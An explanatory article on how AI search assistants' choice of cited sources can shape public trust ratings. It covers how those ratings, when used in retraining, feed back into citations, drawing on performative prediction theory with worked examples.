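# Feedback loops between the sources AI models cite and public trust in those sources

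## How citing a source can change the ratings a model learns from

In a feedback loop between AI citations and public trust, an AI system's choice of sources affects how much people trust them, and that trust then affects which sources the system chooses. This concerns systems such as ChatGPT's search function and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results page. Both use large language models, which are programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text, and both can link to the web pages behind an answer.

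Ordinary search engines also steer people towards some sites, but they leave the reader a list to pick from. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a shift from navigation, where a person chooses among relevant sources, to synthesis, where a person reads a single answer. In synthesis, the software does most of the choosing, and the few outlets it names may be the only ones the reader sees.

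The loop has four links:

1. **Citation.** A model selects some sources and cites them in its answers.
2. **Exposure.** Readers see some outlets more than others.
3. **Trust.** Readers' ratings of those outlets rise or fall.
4. **Retraining.** A developer uses the ratings to retrain the model, or the component that ranks sources for it.

After retraining, the model cites a slightly different mix of sources and the process repeats. Exposure here means how often people see a source named, linked or quoted, mainly in AI answers. A source trust rating is a score people give a source, such as a news outlet, for how much they trust it (for instance, 4 out of 5 in a survey).

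In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe the same kind of loop for recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products or driving routes. Users' choices become training data, and the trained recommender influences their next choices, with no natural end. Trust in sources raises a further difficulty. Someone who comes to like a song because an app kept playing it really does like the song, but people can come to trust a newspaper because an assistant kept citing it, even though the newspaper is no more accurate than before.

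### From a question to a displayed link

To cite a source, an AI system usually writes a search query, retrieves pages, chooses among them, writes the answer and displays the links.

AI models often reword a person's question before sending it to a search engine. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a biotech researcher asking for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking through the results, for a particular compound and a conference. Google calls its own version "query fan-out" in a guide for website owners. A question about a lawn full of weeds can set off several searches at once, including one about herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals. This rewording already affects which sites turn up, since a site that specialises in chemical-free gardening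 is much more likely to appear in the second search than in the first.

Retrieval then produces the candidate pages. Google takes them from its own search index, so a page outside the index cannot be cited. ChatGPT relies on outside search companies and, according to OpenAI's 2024 launch post *Introducing ChatGPT search*, on content that partner publishers supply directly, though any website can choose to appear. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) studied this stage by sending questions to a small OpenAI model through the developer interface, which returns the search queries along with the answer. One search call sends about four queries and brings back a single re-ranked list of pages, and the model's citations come from the pages returned this way.

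Most pages that a model retrieves are not cited in its answer. *What Gets Cited* (2026) calls the selection of citations a "visibility bottleneck". An answer has room for only a handful of links, so a good page can lose its place to another that the model prefers. Much of the feedback loop depends on that preference, because a small advantage can decide whether a reader sees an outlet at all.

The writing step is easiest to see in an older system. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model at OpenAI to search Bing, open pages and quote passages from them. For each quotation, the software stored the passage and the page's title and domain name. When the browsing ended, the model received the question and the stored quotations and wrote an answer with numbered references.

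Which sources readers see depends on how the product displays its citations. ChatGPT may put a citation inside the text, where a desktop reader can hover over it, or list the sources in a side panel that opens at a click. Google shows links within its AI answers, and its article *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* pictures a small preview of the linked site. Readers notice an outlet named in the middle of a sentence, but hardly any see one that is cited only in a closed panel.

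*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a reference to a specific web address that the platform identifies as support for its answer, and groups addresses by their registered domain. A source's citation share is then the fraction of all citations in a set of answers that go to it. Suppose 100 answers contain 400 citations, and 40 of these, spread over 25 answers, go to one newspaper. Its citation share is 10%. Google offers website owners a related figure, impression share, which measures how often AI responses to a group of queries included a link to the site. For the same newspaper, that would be 25%. Neither figure accounts for how many people read each answer, though one answer read by a million people produces more exposure than a thousand answers with one reader each.

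An incumbent is a source that people already know well and models already cite often when the period under study begins. Incumbents start with an advantage in both halves of the feedback loop because newcomers begin with neither citations nor ratings.

### How people's judgments get back into a model

The feedback loop is complete only if someone feeds human judgments back into the system. The several ways of doing this handle sources very differently.

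One kind of rating is the preference vote, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that such rankings are used to train the model towards the kind of output people preferred. Developers cannot ask a person about every answer, so they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the votes. The reward model scores each answer, and the developer adjusts the main model, or picks among its drafts, to get a high score.

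In WebGPT the difference between two such numbers stood for the odds that people would prefer one answer to the other. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), then

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning a vote, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. If a familiar newspaper's name added half a point to an answer's score, and the two answers were otherwise equal, the answer with the name would win about 62% of the votes. WebGPT's largest version wrote 64 drafts and kept the one with the highest reward score. When many drafts are about equally good, half a point can easily determine which one the reader gets.

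Nakano and colleagues told their raters that answers should have trustworthy references, and the raters could add notes on particular aspects of an answer. But the training used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equally good, which combined the raters' opinion of a source with their opinion of everything else in the answer. It would therefore be hard for a developer to find and remove the effect of a famous source's name later.

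A more direct method is to use a table of source scores. The developer asks people how much they trust each outlet on a list, stores the average scores, and has the ranking component favour pages from outlets with high scores. Facebook took this approach with its news feed in 2018, when it surveyed users about their trust in news outlets. With a table, "retraining" may only mean replacing last year's averages with this year's. This changes the language model's citations without changing the model, because it receives the candidate pages in a different order.

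Some current features collect readers' judgments of sources, but there is no public sign that those judgments feed back into the models. In May 2026, Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that it was bringing Preferred Sources to its AI answers. Readers pick their favourite sites, and links to those sites carry a label. Google reported that people had chosen more than 345,000 different sources. These choices are a large record of what readers like, but the announcement describes using them to label links, not to retrain models. Google also tells users in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that their feedback helps it improve the feature, which leaves open whether complaints about a source change how often Google cites it.

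### Trust in a source, reliability, and trust in the answer

A source's reliability is how often its claims prove right. A source trust rating measures how much people trust the source, including people who have only heard of it. A careless national newspaper may have higher ratings than a careful regional one because more people know it. A developer who uses trust ratings to choose sources is hoping that they also track reliability, which may be reasonable when the feedback loop begins but less so after several rounds.

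Readers may also trust or distrust the answer itself, separately from the outlet behind it. An answer can be fluent and correct even when its source is poor, or it can summarize an excellent source badly. For this reason, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) had experts assess sources separately from answer quality when it evaluated a service that answered questions about the EU before a national referendum. Public trust in a source may still differ from the experts' assessment of it.

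A reader may believe an answer because it cites a newspaper she respects, or she may come to respect a newspaper because an assistant she relies on cites it. The second effect is the trust link in the feedback loop. But her existing respect for a newspaper can matter too, because it may make her more likely to vote for an answer that cites it, and preference votes are one of the inputs to training. A study that measures only how much people believe AI answers cannot distinguish these effects.

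### How the loop can run either way

Suppose a man on a small island asks an assistant whether the Sunday ferry still runs in winter. The assistant answers that it does and links to the Harbour Gazette, a local weekly (invented for this example) that he has never read. He goes to the quay and the ferry comes. In a survey a month later, he rates the Gazette 4 out of 5, up from the 3 he would have given it before.

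In another version of this example, the Gazette had reported only that the council was considering an end to the Sunday ferry, but the assistant tells him that, according to the Gazette, the service has stopped. He stays at home, hears from a neighbour that the boat ran as usual, and gives the Gazette a 2, even though the paper printed nothing false.

If many readers have the first experience and the developer retrains on their ratings, the model cites the Gazette more, more people encounter it, and its rating rises again, so the loop reinforces itself. The same loop can also keep a source from being cited. If the model never cites an outlet, readers don't get the chance to be impressed by it, its ratings stay low or missing, and retraining on those ratings doesn't teach the next version of the model to cite it either.

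Misquotation can produce a self-defeating loop. A high score leads the model to cite the Gazette often, some of those citations misquote it, and the errors lower its score. The model then cites the Gazette less, so fewer people see it misquoted, and its reputation may recover until the model starts citing it more again. When a model changes the data it later learns from, machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives a familiar example of a self-defeating prediction, in which a navigation system names the fastest route and so many drivers take it that it becomes slow.

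Aral and colleagues recount a real error of this kind, in which Google's AI results reported that women who had an abortion faced higher risks of infection and haemorrhage. The study had found those risks in women who did not have one. But a misquotation lowers trust in the source only if the reader notices it and blames the source instead of the assistant. Most people who read about the ferry never go near the quay, so they are unlikely to notice the error, and some may come to trust the Gazette more because of a report it never printed.

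### When a rise in trust is not an error

Trust can rise after a citation for good reason, so not every increase is contamination. The man at the quay saw for himself that the Gazette was right about the ferry. If citations lead people to accurate outlets they did not know before, ratings ought to rise, and a model that learns from the new ratings has better evidence than the old ones offered.

A reader who checked nothing can give the same 4 out of 5. He may recognise the newspaper's name, or he may reasonably assume that a clever assistant would not cite a bad newspaper. Such a rating gives the developer no new information because it repeats the model's own earlier judgment. If the developer counts it as independent support, the model becomes more confident in the Gazette even though nobody has examined the newspaper.

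Giving an accurate outlet and an inaccurate one the same exposure, then comparing how much their ratings rise, would help tell these cases apart. If both rise equally, the increase comes from exposure and carries no information about quality. If the accurate outlet gains more, readers are adding information that the model did not already have. A mixture of the two seems likely, so the practical question is how large each part is.

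### What kinds of evidence can test each link

Experiments can test what leads a model to cite a source. *What Gets Cited*, for example, shows a model two sources at a time and changes one feature of the content, hiding the brands and swapping the order so that a change in the model's choice has a known cause. Such tests leave out much of what happens in a live product. Audits fill some of that gap by collecting real answers from deployed systems. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so changes in what people search for could not explain changes in the results. Audits record which sources a system offered, but this is only indirect evidence of exposure. To measure exposure, researchers need to know which answers people opened and read.

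Surveys can show whether people trust the outlets they know, which bears on the trust link, but familiarity may just as easily result from trust as lead to it. Experiments can establish whether familiarity leads to trust by randomly assigning which outlets readers see, but many test a related question instead. For example, in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) showed 1,000 people political news with credibility scores from an AI. This tests trust in a news item that an AI has explicitly rated, not trust in an outlet that an AI has only cited.

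The retraining link is hard to study without records of what companies did with the ratings they collected. Mathematical models and simulations can cover all four links over many rounds, but their builders have to assume how strong each link is. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that studies of recommenders usually have data on users' choices, but not on the recommendations that came before them or how often the platform retrains. They call for recording what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how their reactions entered the next round of training, at every turn of the loop. For AI citations, that would mean keeping records of the answers people saw, the trust ratings they gave afterwards, and how the developer used those ratings.

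## Theory: models that change the data they are trained on

Even without such records, researchers can work out in theory where a feedback loop would lead if they make an assumption about how people respond to a model. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, when he argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecast can change the outcome and still come true, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field.

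Their argument assumes only that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For example, an assistant might publish a forecast, between 0 and 1, of the share of readers who will say they trust a newspaper, and the forecast might influence those readers. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, the curve starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so an unbroken curve must meet the line somewhere. A forecast at that point comes true. There may be several such points, and the argument gives no reason to think that any of them reflects how good the newspaper is.

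### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which has the same main title as the survey, brought this problem into machine learning and gave performative prediction its name. In the paper, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest case for source ratings, θ is the whole table of source scores, with each score treated as a prediction of the outlet's average rating.

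The distribution map, D, gives the data that will arise after a model is deployed. D(θ) is the set of ratings readers would give if the assistant chose its citations using table θ. With a different table, readers would see different outlets and give different ratings. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ, as in weather forecasting, where the forecast has no effect on the weather.

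The map includes every way a model can affect a rating. A reader who checked the newspaper's story and a reader who only recognised its name both contribute to D(θ), which does not distinguish between their ratings. Readers never see the table itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that people usually react to a model's outputs and not to its parameters, so two tables that produce the same citations should produce the same ratings.

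A loss function, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how far the model is wrong about a single piece of data, Z. If the table predicts a 4 and a reader gives a 3, the squared loss is 1. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself gives rise to:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ).

The table affects this number twice, because it makes the predictions and also influences the ratings that they have to match.

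### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it gave rise to would leave it unchanged. In symbols, a stable model θ_PS satisfies

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ_PS).

The data come from the stable model and stay fixed while the developer looks for a better one. If the model were a stable table of source ratings, the developer would deploy it, survey readers, compute the new averages and get the same table back.

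A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ).

In this definition the data change with each candidate table. To compare two tables, a developer would have to know how readers would rate outlets under each, even for tables that nobody has deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this makes optimality much harder to confirm than stability. One survey and one round of retraining are enough to roughly check whether a table is stable, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing the whole distribution map.

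Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. At a stable point, the developer finds no reason in the new data to change the model, although another model might have a lower loss once people had responded to it.

### When retraining settles down

The usual way to deal with changing data is to keep retraining. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version repeated risk minimisation. The developer deploys a model, collects the data that follow, finds the model that fits those data best, and deploys that one:

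θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ_t).

A developer who replaces last year's average ratings with this year's is retraining the model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data are not too sensitive to the model and the loss function is strongly convex and smooth.

Sensitivity, ε, describes how strongly people respond to a change in the model. The data that two models give rise to can differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. In the proof, the gap between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average amount the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. If ε is 0.3, raising one outlet's score by a point can shift the ratings by at most 0.3 points on average.

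Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so any move away from the best model has a clear cost. Smoothness puts a limit, L, on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Retraining then converges whenever

ε < γ/L.

To see why, take two tables that are a distance d apart. The ratings they lead to are at most εd apart, and retraining on those ratings produces two new tables at most (L/γ) × εd apart. The factor L/γ matters because when the loss function is flat, many tables are almost equally good, and a slight change in the ratings can move the best table a long way. If εL/γ is less than 1, each round brings the two tables closer together. Retraining leaves the stable table unchanged, so any other starting table moves towards it, and after k rounds the remaining distance is at most (εL/γ)^k times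 the original. If εL/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of the original.

For a table of averages with squared loss, γ and L are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, meaning that one extra point of score must add less than one point to the next average rating. This depends on how readers respond, so the developer cannot check it by examining the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Collecting one would require deploying many different models on real people, which could be very expensive or even unethical, and the data would still cover only the models deployed. Experiments in the field therefore use invented distributions, or real data with an invented response added.

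Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear and the model is a number between −1 and 1. Each retraining moves the model to whichever end has the lower loss. The data then change sign, so the next retraining moves it back to the other end. The model keeps switching forever, no matter how weakly the data respond to it.

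Many developers adjust a model by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce the loss, instead of refitting it from scratch. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, showed that γ/L is a sharp threshold for this method too. Below it, gradient descent with suitable steps converges to the stable model, and at or above it there are cases where it doesn't. In their experiments, deploying after every new piece of data generally worked better when the model had little influence, and collecting a larger batch first worked better when it had a lot.

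These results apply much more directly to a table of source scores than to a large language model, whose loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reports related stability results for retraining language models.

### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model and an optimal model can differ. The same arithmetic works for trust in two outlets. Suppose a survey asks readers whether they trust an incumbent outlet and whether they trust a newcomer. Before any feedback, 70% trust the incumbent and 30% trust the newcomer. The model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of readers trust the incumbent and 0.5 − θ trust the newcomer.

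The predictions affect the citations, and the citations affect the readers. The share that trusts the incumbent becomes 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the share that trusts the newcomer becomes 0.3 − 0.2θ. The sensitivity ε is therefore 0.2. In the paper's notation the original lean towards the incumbent is μ, here also 0.2, and the two solutions are

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.6 = 0.333.

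If the developer starts with θ = 0, successive rounds of retraining give 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round reduces the distance to the stable value, 0.25, to a fifth of what it was.

| Model | θ | Predicted trust in the incumbent | Trust after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any feedback | 0.200 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
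| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest average loss even though it overstates trust in the incumbent by more than six percentage points. Individual yes-or-no answers are easier to predict when readers mostly agree. The overstatement moves readers slightly closer to agreement, which reduces the average loss by more than the inaccuracy adds to it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. It moves people towards data that are easier to fit, whereas learning fits the data that exist now. While the stable model is in use, the optimal model has a higher loss on the current data, 0.1944 against 0.1875. If the developer switches to the optimal model, its loss falls to 0.1833 once readers respond to it. A platform's performative power is how far it can steer people in this way.

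The word "optimal" is therefore misleading for source ratings. A developer who wants people to trust accurate outlets has no reason to prefer the model with θ = 0.333, which predicts ratings better by widening the gap between the incumbent and the newcomer.

The two solutions sometimes coincide. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a route on which a forecast of a slow journey keeps some drivers away. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each minute of the forecast above 30 shortens the actual journey by 0.2 minutes. A forecast of 42 minutes for a rainy day then leads to a journey of 39.6. Retraining on each new journey time gives journeys of 40.08 minutes, then 39.98, and the forecasts settle at 40. Because nothing in this example is random, the stable forecast is exactly right and no other forecast can be more accurate. If a newspaper loses trust whenever an assistant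 cites and misquotes it, its score could settle in the same way, swinging above and below the final value by less each time.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model and an optimal model are at most 2Kε/γ apart if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too abruptly with the data. Here K measures how quickly the loss changes with the data, so the two models are close when feedback is weak (small ε). The bound is of little use when feedback is strong, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier work with examples in which stable models have the highest possible performative risk.

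### Why a stable model can be wrong about reliability

None of these definitions depends on whether an outlet's claims are true. Suppose the incumbent and the newcomer in the example are equally accurate. They would have the same score in a table of reliability, but the stable model predicts that 75% of readers trust the incumbent and 25% trust the newcomer, and a survey confirms both figures. The gap was 40 percentage points before the model existed, perhaps because the incumbent was more famous, and the model has added another 10.

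A larger survey would measure the same 75% more precisely without revealing the mistake. Testing the model on held-out ratings would not reveal it either, because those ratings come from readers who saw the same citations. The scores stop changing and the predictions match the data, just as they would if the scores were accurate and readers judged outlets correctly.

The error may still be small. If ε were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the stable model would predict 71% trust in the incumbent, up from the original 70%. A stable table is a reasonably good guide to reliability if readers' opinions would have been a good guide without the model and the model has little influence on them. But convergence provides no evidence about what readers know about the outlets or how strongly citations affect them.

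### When opinions change slowly

The basic theory assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first they had encountered. But someone who saw a newspaper cited every day last year may keep trusting it after the citations stop. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next set of data depends on both the current model and the previous data.

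One of their examples is geometric decay:

new data = (1 − δ) × old data + δ × D(θ).

Here δ is the fraction of opinion that adjusts to the current model in each round. Suppose an outlet has an average rating of 3, the current table would eventually bring it to 4, and δ is 0.25. If the developer doesn't change the table, the rating rises to 3.25, then 3.44, 3.58 and 3.68. A developer who surveyed readers after one round would see only a quarter of the eventual effect and could easily conclude that citations hardly matter. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in some settings people may take years to adjust.

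In this version the loop settles at a stable pair, which consists of a model and a set of data. The model fits the data as well as any model can, and the data no longer change while that model stays in use. Brown and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches such a pair if

ε × (1 + L/γ) < 1,

where ε now limits the influence of the old data as well as the influence of the model. With squared loss, ε must be below 0.5 instead of below 1.

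The stricter limit is necessary because past ratings can affect future ones twice. They persist in people's opinions, and they also determine the retrained model, which influences people again. Brown and colleagues show this with a rule in which the next outcome is 1 + ε × (old outcome) + ε × (model's prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to the old outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 2ε × (old outcome). Starting from 3 with ε = 0.4, the outcomes are 3.4, 3.72 and so on, approaching 5. With ε = 0.6, they are 4.6, 6.52, 8.82 and so on, growing without limit. If past opinions did not carry over, ε = 0.6 would be low enough for retraining to converge. Real survey ratings have a maximum, so an outlet whose ratings grew this way would end up at the top of the scale.

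However, the process can still converge when opinion changes slowly. Under geometric decay, with a table of averages, a response strength of 0.2 in D(θ) and δ = 0.25, each round leaves 80% of the distance to the stable value, compared with 20% if opinion adjusted at once. The stable value is the same in both cases, but reaching it takes much longer when opinion is slow.

Brown and colleagues also ran a simulation based on credit data for 18,357 people. They made three copies of this population: one responded to the current classifier, one to the previous classifier and one to the classifier before that. They tried three response strengths, and at the two weaker ones the classifier became highly accurate long before it stopped changing. If source ratings followed a similar pattern, a model could predict this year's ratings well while the feedback loop was still changing them.

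The authors are cautious about applying their theorem. An institution controls its own loss function, but it has no clear way to verify that people respond according to a fixed rule, let alone to measure how sensitive that rule is. They suggest concluding only that retraining is sensible if people don't respond too strongly to the model.

### Stability without assumptions about readers

Citations may break the sensitivity condition in a more basic way. An answer contains so few links that a tiny fall in an outlet's score can remove its citation altogether. Farina and Perdomo give a comparable case from schools, which often offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Research in Wisconsin found a jump in graduation rates at such a cut-off. No finite ε satisfies the condition when the response jumps like this. For an assistant that answers millions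 of different questions, the jumps may average out into a more gradual response, since an outlet that narrowly loses its place in one answer will keep it in another.

A single cut-off can rule out a stable model. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and an assistant cites an outlet whenever the outlet's score is at least ½. When the assistant cites the outlet, it misquotes it so badly that the next rating is 0; otherwise the rating returns to 1. No score matches the rating it produces, so retraining on the latest rating makes the score alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. The mathematics comes from an example by Perdomo and colleagues.

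Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by requiring a random mixture of models to be stable, rather than a single model. They use online algorithms, which update a model as each new piece of data arrives. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. For any algorithm with this property, they prove that a random mixture of all the models it has produced is stable to within Regret/T, on average over the data it happened to see. To use the mixture, a developer would keep every past version and pick one at random each time.

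The result holds under any distribution map, provided the loss is bounded, because these algorithms have guarantees that hold even against an opponent who sees each model and then chooses the data on which it performs worst. Readers who react to citations, however strangely, cannot be worse than such an opponent. The only remaining difference is between the data the algorithm draws and the data it would see on average, and the proof shows that this difference cancels out in expectation.

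The outlet with the cut-off is an example of this kind of stability if the developer uses the average of all past ratings instead of the latest one. Starting from 0, the scores are then 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on, approaching ½. Roughly half of the ratings are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed score would have predicted them noticeably better overall. But the outlet still moves in and out of the answers, because ½ reaches the cut-off and 3/7 doesn't, and every rating is about half the scale away from its prediction.

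The guarantee holds on average over a mixture of many models, and it compares them with alternatives only on the ratings that readers actually gave. It doesn't cover the ratings readers would have given if the developer had deployed something else. A mixture can therefore be stable and still have a high performative risk, or give high scores to outlets that readers trust only because they have seen them so often. Farina and Perdomo say that common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops, but they mean loops in which a developer must keep retraining because each new model no longer fits the data. Their theorem doesn't rule out a loop in which an incumbent outlet's lead over the others keeps growing.

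The guarantee also requires retraining on the whole history of data, so a developer who throws away last year's ratings can't rely on it. The bound shrinks slowly with the number of deployments, T. It shrinks roughly as log(T)/T for strongly convex losses and as 1/√T for losses that are only convex. In the second case, making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many deployments, and a developer who retrains once a month completes only twelve a year.

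Randomness avoids the need to find a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo report that this task can be PPAD-hard when feedback is strong, meaning it is at least as hard as a group of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. They also extend their result to opinions with memory. In that setting, they guarantee that no fixed model would have predicted the data much better, averaged over time, than the whole sequence of deployed models did.

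That extension also covers changes unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that depend partly on the deployed model and partly on outside events, so the stable and optimal models can themselves change over time. Trust in news sources clearly depends on both. A newspaper that admits to inventing a story will lose readers' trust whether or not an assistant has been citing it.

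## Theory: what repeated retraining on trust ratings converges to

A newspaper's rating depends partly on the newspaper itself and partly on how often readers have seen an assistant cite it. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt writes these as two separate terms, so it is possible to calculate where each rating ends up after many rounds of retraining. His example is a video platform that gives more prominence to the videos it expects people to watch for longest. The prominence makes people watch them for even longer, but watch time also depends on a video's quality, which the platform's predictions don't change.

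### A stable signal and a feedback term

Applied to source ratings, the assumption is that

expected rating = s + β × current score.

The stable signal, s, is the part of a rating that doesn't depend on what the model shows. The feedback strength, β, is how much a source's next rating rises for each unit of the model's current score for it. If a source has a stable signal of 0.3, a β of 0.5 and a current score of 0.4, its next average rating should be 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

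At each retraining, the developer picks a new score for every outlet. Hardt uses squared loss plus a penalty on large scores, which is a form of regularisation. The new score, a, is the number that minimises the average of

(a − rating)² + δa²,

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of this expression is zero when a equals the expected rating divided by 1 + δ, so

new score = (s + β × old score) / (1 + δ).

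Without a penalty, the new score is just the average rating. Starting from a score of 0, the first retraining gives s, the second gives s + βs, and the third gives s + βs + β²s. If β is between −1 and 1, the total approaches

stable score = s / (1 − β).

This is the performatively stable score, and each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to it by β.

With a β of 0.5, the stable score is twice the stable signal, and with a β of 0.9 it is ten times the signal. If all outlets have the same β, retraining enlarges every signal by the same factor, so the scores are too high but in the right order and proportions. Hardt describes this as converging to the direction of the stable signal. Even if a click on a platform is 90% due to the model's ranking and only 10% due to an item's quality, he expects retraining to settle on quality eventually.

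### Damping strong feedback

If β is 1 or more and there is no penalty, the scores never settle. An outlet with s = 0.2 and β = 1.5 would go from 0 to 0.2, 0.5, 0.95, 1.63 and so on. The general convergence theorem is no help here because it covers only weak responses. With a penalty, however, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable score by β/(1 + δ) instead of β, so the scores converge whenever

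|β| < 1 + δ,

and they settle at s/(1 + δ − β). A penalty of δ = 1 brings this outlet to rest at 0.4. An outlet with a signal of 0.3 and the same β settles at 0.6, which keeps the ratio of 2 to 3. For positive β, setting δ to twice β is always enough.

Developers normally use regularisation to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. Here it makes the scores smaller than the ratings, so the scores have less influence on the next round.

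This works only if a smaller score brings a source less exposure. If an assistant cites whichever outlet has the highest score, halving every score leaves the citations unchanged, and readers respond as they did before. Hardt's other method, normalisation, suits this case better. After each retraining, the developer rescales the whole table to a fixed length (for instance, so that the squares of the scores add up to 1), which keeps the proportions between outlets and discards the overall size. Each round then adds the same stable signal to a table of fixed length, and the proportions move towards those of the signal. Hardt proved that this happens for any positive β that is the same for every outlet, provided that the first table doesn't point in exactly the opposite direction to the signal.

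Strong feedback still slows the process down. If two outlets have signals of 0.2 and 0.3, both have a β of 3, and the first table wrongly gives the weaker outlet twice the score of the stronger one, the stronger outlet moves ahead only at the ninth retraining. With Hardt's split of 90% ranking and 10% quality, the error in direction shrinks by about a tenth per round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. For a developer who retrains once a year, convergence could take decades.

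A different kind of penalty holds each new score close to the previous one. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, use it to deal with sampling error. If a developer surveys the same number of readers every round, the scores never settle completely, because each survey's random error enters the table and feedback carries part of it into the next survey. In their simplest case, the long-run variance of a score is 1/(1 − β²) times the variance from a single survey, which is 1.6 times when β is 0.6 and 5.3 times when β is 0.9. These fluctuations die out if the penalty grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The penalty doesn't reduce the enlargement, however, because it pulls scores towards the last table and not towards zero, so the scores still converge to s/(1 − β).

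### When citations help some outlets more than others

β probably varies between outlets, because it depends on how much extra exposure a higher score brings and how much that exposure changes people's trust. A national newspaper covers thousands of subjects, so a higher score could bring it far more citations than the same increase would bring to a weekly that covers one island. That would give the newspaper a larger β. But most readers have already made up their minds about the newspaper, so a citation might raise trust in the weekly more. The theory cannot determine which effect is larger.

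These invented numbers illustrate the first possibility. Outlet A is an incumbent with a stable signal of 0.20 and a β of 0.6. Outlet B has a stronger signal of 0.30 but a lower β of 0.2. Both start with a score of 0, and there is no penalty.

| Retraining | Outlet A (β = 0.6) | Outlet B (β = 0.2) | Outlet B if its β were 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
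| 2 | 0.320 | 0.360 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.372 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.374 | 0.653 |
| Stable score | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

A settles at 0.20/0.4 = 0.50 and B at 0.30/0.8 = 0.375, so the weaker outlet ranks higher. The misranking comes entirely from the difference in feedback. If both had a β of 0.6, they would settle at 0.50 and 0.75, in the correct order. B leads after the first two retrainings and A overtakes it at the third, so a developer who checked the table after two rounds would not see the problem.

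A better optimiser would not avoid the problem either. Kabra and Patel proved that when feedback changes only the average of the data, not its spread, the stable model under squared loss is also the performatively optimal one. If citations affect ratings in that way, the table that puts A first has the lowest possible loss on the ratings it produces.

With B's β at 0.2, A overtakes it only if A's β is above about 0.47. When feedback is strong, a much smaller difference is enough. With B's β at 0.9 and the two signals still in the ratio of 2 to 3, A needs a β of just over 0.93. Hardt gives the formula for unequal β and notes that the stable scores then need not align with the signal. His conclusion that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives therefore depends on their β values being nearly equal, and the stronger the feedback, the closer those values must be.

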